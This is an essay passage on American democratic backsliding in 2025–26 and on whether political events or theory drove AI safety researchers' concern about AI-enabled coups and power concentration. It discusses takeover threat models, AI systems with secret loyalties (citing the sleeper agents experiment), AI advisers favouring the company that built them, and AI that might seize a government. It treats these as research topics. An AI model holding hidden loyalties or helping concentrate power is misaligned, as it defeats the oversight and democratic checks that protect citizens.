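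The scores can also move quickly. *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, from the conservative opinion site Liberty Nation, notes that the Bright Line Watch rating fell from 60 to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. A foreign raid is weak evidence about elections at home, but the experts may have been reacting to something more relevant. Bright Line Watch's *Our Work* records that the government had also begun sending up to 2,000 extra homeland security staff to Minnesota that week.

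Dislike of Trump can't easily explain why the average rose from 53 to 60 while he was still president. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that federal judges, lawyers and law professors also thought the rule of law was at its lowest point in at least a decade, though they could share the political scientists' pessimism. The fall was probably real, but pessimism may well have made it look larger than it was.

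### The administration's account

Trump and his supporters describe many of the same changes as a return to democracy. In a February 2025 order, he complained that independent regulators used substantial executive power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the American people. On this account, unelected officials had been blocking what voters chose, and experts are giving the country lower ratings because voters finally got their way.

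The Supreme Court has accepted part of this. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it struck down the legal protections that stopped presidents from firing the heads of independent agencies at will. At least three-quarters of Bright Line Watch's experts called the ruling a threat to democracy. Someone who thinks an elected president should control every agency could accept all of V-Dem's observations about weaker oversight and still disagree that it was a loss.

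That defence doesn't cover pressure on the media, which doesn't make any official more accountable and leaves voters knowing less. It also leaves out that voters elect Congress too, and that Congress made those agencies independent by law. When the new Congress starts demanding documents in January, the administration's response will show how much it values elected control.

*Slaughter* also affects oversight of AI companies, because the case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act if a company breaks the White House Accord. Its commissioners now have to worry about losing their jobs if they pursue a company the president likes or spare one he dislikes.

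### Court orders and troops

In March 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the government to turn round planes carrying Venezuelan deportees, but they landed in El Salvador. Government lawyers argued that his spoken order did not bind them and that the planes had already left American airspace. The government had also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia by mistake, and in April the Supreme Court told it to facilitate his return. The government brought him back in June to face criminal charges. In both cases it obeyed slowly and read the orders as narrowly as it could, without openly claiming a right to ignore the courts. In the DOGE litigation it also gave a judge false information, which can make an order ineffective even if no one defies it.

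Trump's use of troops was more alarming, but the outcome was more reassuring. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) noted that he had deployed the military to Los Angeles and Washington by September 2025. In Los Angeles he took control of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes. He then tried to do the same in Chicago, but in December the Supreme Court refused to let him. About a week later he announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

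The president gave way to judges who had no soldiers to enforce their ruling. But he had little to lose by doing so, because the dispute was about crime and immigration, not whether he would stay in office. The episode also doesn't show what soldiers would do if a president ignored such a ruling, because they never had to choose between him and the courts.

### Prosecutors, jurors and the press

In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute several of his opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey. The federal prosecutor responsible, Erik Siebert, had doubts about the cases and left under pressure. Trump replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, one of his former personal lawyers, and within days she obtained an indictment of Comey. Siebert's departure was much like what happened to the officials who resisted DOGE.

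But a judge and grand jurors then blocked the plan, and Trump couldn't replace them the way a president can usually replace a prosecutor. In November the judge dismissed the charges against Comey because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. The same ruling ended a case against Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. Prosecutors tried to charge James again in December, but two grand juries refused.

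Journalists are easier to pressure through the companies that employ them. According to Stelter (2026), V-Dem's researchers gave the "suppression and intimidation of media and dissenting voices" as a main reason for the American decline, and judged freedom of expression to be at its lowest since the Second World War. The threats to broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war fit this pattern, and a media company that also needs approval for a merger has even more to lose.

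### Congress and the midterms

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026 and rarely investigated the president. Democrats won control of both houses in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. They won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, their most in over 30 years, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

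Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that federal agents did not interfere at the polls, though many people had feared they would, and that most of the election deniers who ran for posts overseeing statewide elections lost. Officials also completed some very close counts. In Minnesota, a Republican congressman lost by just over 300 votes out of more than 320,000, and a recount confirmed the result.

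On election night Trump said that of course he would accept the midterm results, but by 9 November he was casting doubt on them (Schneid, 2026, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*). A poll later found that 66% of Americans thought the elections had been fair, but fewer than half of Republicans did. Among Republicans, 52% trusted the count, down from more than 80% after Trump won in 2024 but up from 22% after he lost in 2020.

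The Democrats' winning Congress is good evidence that elections still mattered in the US. A president who had nearly completed an executive coup would not have let the other party win. The result is weaker evidence about what would happen if Trump had to give up the presidency. He wasn't on the ballot, and Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, which left little to dispute. A presidential election decided by 10,000 votes in one state would be a much harder test.

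The new majority can do much more to expose a power grab than to end one. Democrats plan to use subpoenas and a wave of investigations as a check on the president, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. They can also impeach him without Republican help. But removing him would take 67 Senate votes, 11 more than they have, and they are 30 votes short of the 290 needed in the House to override a veto. If an official ignores a subpoena, Congress normally has to ask the Justice Department, whose officials work for the president, to prosecute.

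### How researchers connect backsliding to AI

In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that established democracies have resisted military coups well but have recently looked much less safe from executive coups. He gave Hungary as an example of backsliding and said many commentators thought the same was happening "to a very large extent" in the United States. In such a country, AI would help a leader who was already weakening the checks on him.

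One way AI could help a leader carry out an executive coup is by giving him better strategy than his opponents. Such coups tend to be long struggles that either side can lose. Davidson pointed out that Venezuela's future autocrat, Hugo Chávez, spent time in prison before voters elected him. A leader with exclusive access to very capable AI might make fewer mistakes and anticipate his opponents' moves.

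AI could free a leader from having to keep a coalition together. Today a leader who wants more power needs a justification his supporters can believe, and some of them will balk if he goes too far.

Amodei similarly argued in his January 2026 essay that because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He added that some of those safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, but he didn't name the countries.

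The main fear about AI is that a leader could use it to make democratic backsliding permanent. Leaders dismantled democracies long before AI could help them, and a president may still need only loyal appointees and frightened broadcasters, but many such leaders eventually lose. Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the courts, and experts now rate Poland's democracy slightly above that of the US. In the United States, the steps Trump failed to complete depended on grand jurors, judges and local election officials, whom he could not easily do without.

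That makes the connection plausible but doesn't show that it is close. A leader would have to put AI in the jobs of people who now limit him. Weakening courts or regulators is a separate process, and either can happen without the other. The two are connected when a weakened check was supposed to control the AI. If Congress doesn't investigate what the Pentagon buys, for instance, people outside the executive branch may never find out whose orders the Pentagon's AI follows.

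### Which checks has AI touched?

Checks on a president work in different ways, and today's AI has affected some of them much more than others.

| What the check relies on | Who provided it in 2025 and 2026 | How AI has affected it so far |
|---|---|---|
| People refusing | Grand jurors, prosecutors, civil servants, election officials | Hardly at all, because people still do these jobs |
| Rival power | Courts, Congress, states, companies | Through the AI industry's money and its disputes with government, more than through what AI can do |
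| Information | Journalists, whistleblowers, auditors, researchers | Most directly, by making surveillance cheaper and giving companies influence over what chatbots tell people |

The theory of AI-enabled coups centres on people's ability to refuse to cooperate, which is also what has changed least. Even if AI could do the work of the people who now refuse, some of them would be hard to replace without changing the law. Americans have a constitutional right to a grand jury of citizens in serious federal cases, and thousands of state and local officials run elections without answering to the president.

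Rival power has changed more, mainly because AI companies have become rich and important to the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company can also be a rival power, at least while it can afford the legal fees. All of this happened without AI that could outwit a court or a legislature.

There is a little evidence on whether AI could give a leader better political judgement. Before the midterms, Bright Line Watch compared forecasts from humans and AI systems. The AI systems gave higher odds that at least two losing candidates in close races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. High-profile losers did concede, so the human forecasts seem to have been more accurate. One question can't settle much, and AI forecasting will probably improve, but it would have been unwise for a president to rely on it to plan a coup in 2026.

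Present AI matters most through its effect on information. The danger Schneier warned of in combined government databases requires only software that can search them, which already exists. An official who fears that a machine is reading her messages may decide not to call a journalist, even if nobody is monitoring her. Grok's problems in 2025 showed how easily someone inside a company can change what a chatbot tells the public.

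The 2026 midterms were somewhat reassuring about a different danger, that AI would flood the country with false stories. Although convincing fake text and images were far easier to produce than in 2020, researchers found that rumours of a rigged election spread much less than they had that year, according to Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet*. The rumours grew again once Trump began to question the results. A president's encouragement apparently mattered more than how easily people could make the material.

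Another weakness of elections is that they happen rarely. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could progress so fast that elections come too far apart to have much influence. Americans who voted for a new Congress on 3 November must wait two months for it to meet and two years for their next national vote.

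## Did the events change what safety researchers believed?

The worry that someone could use AI to seize power predates both the OpenAI board crisis and Trump's second term. OpenAI's founders were already arguing in 2017 about who might become an AGI dictator. Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, 17 months after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman and less than three months after Trump returned to office. These events may have made safety researchers more worried about power grabs, but AI was also improving quickly, so the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

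### Three explanations

The events may have persuaded researchers who hadn't taken the danger seriously. Or theory and faster AI progress may have persuaded them, and the events only gave them examples. It's also possible that researchers' beliefs changed little, but the events made funders, journalists and officials more willing to listen.

| Explanation | Timing it predicts | Who would have changed their mind | Reasons they would give |
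|---|---|---|---|
| Events persuaded researchers | New work starts soon after an event | Researchers who had dismissed the danger, especially those close to the event | The event |
| Theory and AI progress persuaded them | New work follows technical results, and some of it predates the events | Researchers who came to expect AI that can do most human work | What future AI could do |
| Events won researchers an audience | Interest rises after an event, while the argument stays the same | Mostly funders, journalists and officials | Researchers repeat their old reasons, and their new readers mention the event |

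More than one of these can be true. Someone could have accepted the theory in 2022 and decided to work on it only after watching a president replace officials who had resisted him. Events can also change some beliefs more easily than others. The events at OpenAI in 2023 could well change someone's mind about company boards, but they could not show that AI will one day replace soldiers.

### What researchers say persuaded them

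Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that the board's failure to fire Altman was bad, which comes close to naming an event as the reason for his views. But someone could agree with him about the board without thinking a power grab had become more likely. The next year, Leopold Aschenbrenner went further and used the failure of AI companies' special governance structures as an argument for a government project. Forethought's researchers had seen the same crisis and came to distrust such a project, so the crisis alone can't have determined whom researchers feared.

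Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, gives reasons that depend on future AI and would apply under any president. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that people have leverage today because nobody can take away their ability to work. Even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into labour, because he has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do what he wants. With AI, he could buy more computing power and run more copies.

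Tom Davidson gives current politics a larger role. In his AXRP interview, he started with the risks that exist without AI, including democratic backsliding in the United States, then turned to what AI would add. Recent political events may have raised his starting estimate of the risk, but most of his argument concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. He also cited friction between Trump and the military over using troops to deter protests as evidence that one check still works, since it would be hard to get American soldiers to help with a coup.

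Other people say they took up the subject because of what Davidson and Hadshar had said or written. The podcast host Nathan Labenz said in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, that he shared an interview about AI-enabled coups after hearing Davidson on another podcast. Forethought says Hadshar's profile of power concentration for 80,000 Hours partly prompted her later discussion with Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA. A grantmaker who commented on that profile, without mentioning any event, thought the risk was at least as great as that of an AI takeover and doubted that safety researchers had been right to concentrate on misalignment.

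These accounts suggest that theory influenced researchers more than events did, but they come from a few people, most of whom already worked on the subject or followed it closely. People can also be wrong about what persuaded them. A researcher who became uneasy while reading about DOGE in February might read a good paper in April and credit the paper for their concern.

### When the researchers did their work

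Forethought's analysis of a single Western AGI project came out in early December 2024, about seven weeks before Trump's inauguration, so it can't have been a response to DOGE or anything else the new administration did. It could have been a response to the OpenAI crisis of a year earlier, or to Trump's election victory in November.

The start of work on the coups report is harder to date. Its reference list includes the dates on which Forethought's researchers consulted many of their sources. They opened two papers on AI risk in September 2023, before the OpenAI crisis, but they may not have started the report by then, because researchers often reuse old bibliographies. They consulted Aschenbrenner's essays in September 2024. Nearly all the other dates fall between 27 January and 11 April 2025, when DOGE was in the news almost every day.

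The researchers were finishing the report while officials were losing their posts for resisting DOGE, but the main text never mentions DOGE, Trump or the OpenAI crisis. The reference list does include a news story about Trump's announcement of $500 billion in private AI investment. It also includes an article, accessed on 12 March 2025, about the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the attorney general resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The researchers may have been thinking of the officials who had just left the Treasury and Social Security, but the massacre is also one of the most famous American examples of officials refusing a president's orders.

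The report's omission of the OpenAI crisis can't have been an oversight, because Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, was among its reviewers. The report says that chief executives have enormous power over their companies, and it recommends strong, independent boards. The crisis would have supported the claim about chief executives but raised an awkward question about the recommendation.

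The researchers discussed technical developments much more openly. They cited the "sleeper agents" experiment of January 2024 as a proof of concept for secret loyalties, and a March 2025 paper on auditing models for hidden objectives as an early step toward detecting such loyalties. These citations are consistent with AI research having persuaded them. But technical results are easier to cite in a paper about technology, so the researchers might have cited them even if something else had first made them worry.

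Two other papers from 2025 reached similar conclusions with different arguments. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in the same month as the coups report, starts from companies' internal use of advanced AI. These companies could acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have. The paper warns that AI systems or the people controlling them could then take over a government, possibly without intending to.

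*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from very fast technological change in general. It argues that a regime could keep AI supporters permanently loyal more easily than human ones, and could store and copy itself. But it also notes that better surveillance could help catch a group plotting a coup.

Several researchers made such arguments within the same few months, which is consistent with AI progress having prompted the arguments. But the researchers were also living through the same political events, and the phrase "AI-enabled coups" appears in both papers published that April, which suggests that their authors were not working in isolation.

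### Two versions of a profile

80,000 Hours has published two profiles of this danger, and comparing them might show whether the events of 2025 became part of the argument. The first, *AI-enabled power grabs* (April 2025), is short, draws largely on Forethought's report, and mentions none of the recent events. Its main historical example is Britain, whose early lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it build an empire.

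Hadshar wrote the much longer replacement, *Extreme power concentration*, which came out in December 2025. By then DOGE had started and ended, the government had bought part of Intel, and Trump had sent troops into American cities. A September 2026 copy of the profile, which includes some later edits, doesn't mention any of these events, the OpenAI crisis, or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

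80,000 Hours added mostly theory to its second profile. The first covered takeovers by AI developers, military coups and political leaders who entrench themselves. The second also covers extreme wealth and the loss of people's ability to understand what is happening, and it has a long section of objections, such as that AI might not become powerful enough to make any of this possible.

The new profile's facts about the real world are mostly older or more general. Hadshar notes that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981 and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. She calls a slide from democracy all the way to dictatorship rare and refers readers to a 2021 book. In her scenario, a company called Apex AI comes to dominate a government council by supplying the council's AI advisers. She says the companies and institutions are made up and that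 she has no real-world actors in mind.

The profile warns that AI advisers might favour the company that built them, but it omits an obvious example. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok was searching for Elon Musk's opinions. The profile mentions Grok only when it gives the cost of training Grok 4.

If the politics of 2025 had been the main reason for rewriting the profile, we would expect the new version to include at least one example from that year's politics. The comparison therefore counts against the first explanation, though only for one organisation. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because someone making small edits to an old page may not add new examples.

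### Why authors might leave out names

Authors may have practical reasons to leave out an event that worried them. Davidson told AXRP that talk of coups can sound extreme and seem like "pointing fingers to individuals". In many settings he would rather talk about "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers claim and nobody has tampered with it. He would also replace "preventing an executive coup" with phrases like "checks and balances" and "the rule of law".

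80,000 Hours worries that warnings could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by leading rivals to seize power first because each expects the others to try. People who stand to gain from concentrated power might also organise against safeguards. The profile therefore recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". That may help explain its new title, although the new profile also covers more than power grabs.

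Another reason for Forethought to be tactful is that it needs powerful people to cooperate. It wants AI companies to share information with legislators from all the major parties, and it hopes that even powerful leaders will support safeguards because they can't be sure who will be able to seize power. A report that presented Trump as the likely plotter would lose many Republican readers before they reached the recommendations, and using Altman as the example might put off readers at OpenAI.

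An author's silence about an event may be only weak evidence that the event didn't persuade them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event persuaded a particular author, that persuaded authors would name the event 30% of the time, and that other authors would name it as an example 10% of the time. Finding no mention of the event then lowers the 50% to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any group of authors who usually avoid naming politicians.

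### What surveys and counts could add

A handful of texts can't show what safety researchers in general believe. A good survey would ask the same people, before and after an event, how likely they thought an AI-enabled power grab was and when they expected AGI. If they came to think a power grab was more likely but their AGI forecasts stayed the same, the event would be a more likely cause than AI progress. The reverse would be true if both answers changed together.

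Knowing when each researcher started worrying, and about whom, would also help show whether events or theory persuaded them. Some of those who fear a deliberate power grab mostly fear the head of an AI company, while others mostly fear a head of state. If events persuaded them, those who became worried in the months after the OpenAI crisis should mostly fear chief executives, and those who became worried in 2025 should mostly fear presidents. If theory persuaded them, whom they fear should depend little on when they became worried.

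Counting posts and papers is easier, but the counts need to allow for growth in the field. If posts about power grabs tripled in two years while posts about AI safety doubled, the share about power grabs would have risen by only half. It would also be hard to tell from a count which researchers had changed their minds and which had found more readers.

80,000 Hours cites a forecast in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. This is relevant to whether a power grab will become possible, but it doesn't show whether the researchers expect one.

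### The OpenAI crisis

The 2023 crisis seems the most likely of these events to have changed researchers' minds, but mainly about how much a company can restrain its own leaders. Ord and Aschenbrenner both drew that lesson from it. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that many of OpenAI's safety staff left within a year of the crisis. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024, and Lilian Weng, who led safety work, left in November.

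The people who left may have concluded that they could achieve little from inside, as some commentators think, but their departures don't prove it. The departures are even weaker evidence that they were worried about power grabs. For instance, someone worried only about misalignment could have made Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities.

Some former employees still saw value in formal controls. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring, which they said would remove important safeguards. They would have had little reason to defend the nonprofit's authority if the crisis had convinced them it was worthless. They appealed to state officials as well as to the nonprofit's directors, so they may have learned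 that a board needs support from outside the company.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

A congressional commission's call in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project for AI" appears more clearly in Forethought's work than the more dramatic events do. The main text of the coups report cites the call as a reason to think that governments might centralise AI development. The researchers had probably started their analysis of a single project before the call, though, since they published it only two weeks later.

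The recommendation showed that a step researchers considered dangerous had official support, which is a good reason to work on it sooner, but it wasn't evidence about whether AI would be able to replace a president's staff. In this case, an event seems to have changed which part of an existing theory looked urgent.

### The politics of 2025

The new administration's effect is harder to judge. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025, Davidson used Russia, Venezuela and Hungary as examples of democratic backsliding. On AXRP in August, he also cited the United States, though he attributed the view that it was backsliding to commentators. This suggests American politics had become a more useful example, but his argument about AI had not changed.

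One invented scenario in the coups report also resembles DOGE. A popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch and put his instructions first, with only minimal checks that it obeys the law. Officials resign and the press objects, but he replaces staff with loyal AI anyway. Someone following the news in early 2025 could easily have written this with DOGE in mind, but it also follows directly from the theory, because a president who wants obedient AI would start with the part of government he already runs.

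The events of 2025 may have won researchers a bigger audience, but they had not brought much public funding by that autumn. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem, and fewer working on it full time. It knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Political events may have made more people worry about democracy without making them worry about AI.

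### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute came too late to have caused the main arguments, but it could have changed what researchers recommend. In April 2025 Forethought described contracts between AI companies and governments as a particularly promising safeguard, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic had such terms, but the Pentagon didn't need to change them because it could punish Anthropic and buy from OpenAI.

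A researcher who learned from this would probably trust one company's contract less and a law that covers every supplier more. The September 2026 copy of the 80,000 Hours profile still recommends working on the terms of such contracts and doesn't discuss what happened to Anthropic's contract. This may be another case of tact or slow editing, or it may be a reasonable judgment that stronger contracts are still worth having, since Anthropic's refusal at least made the disagreement public.
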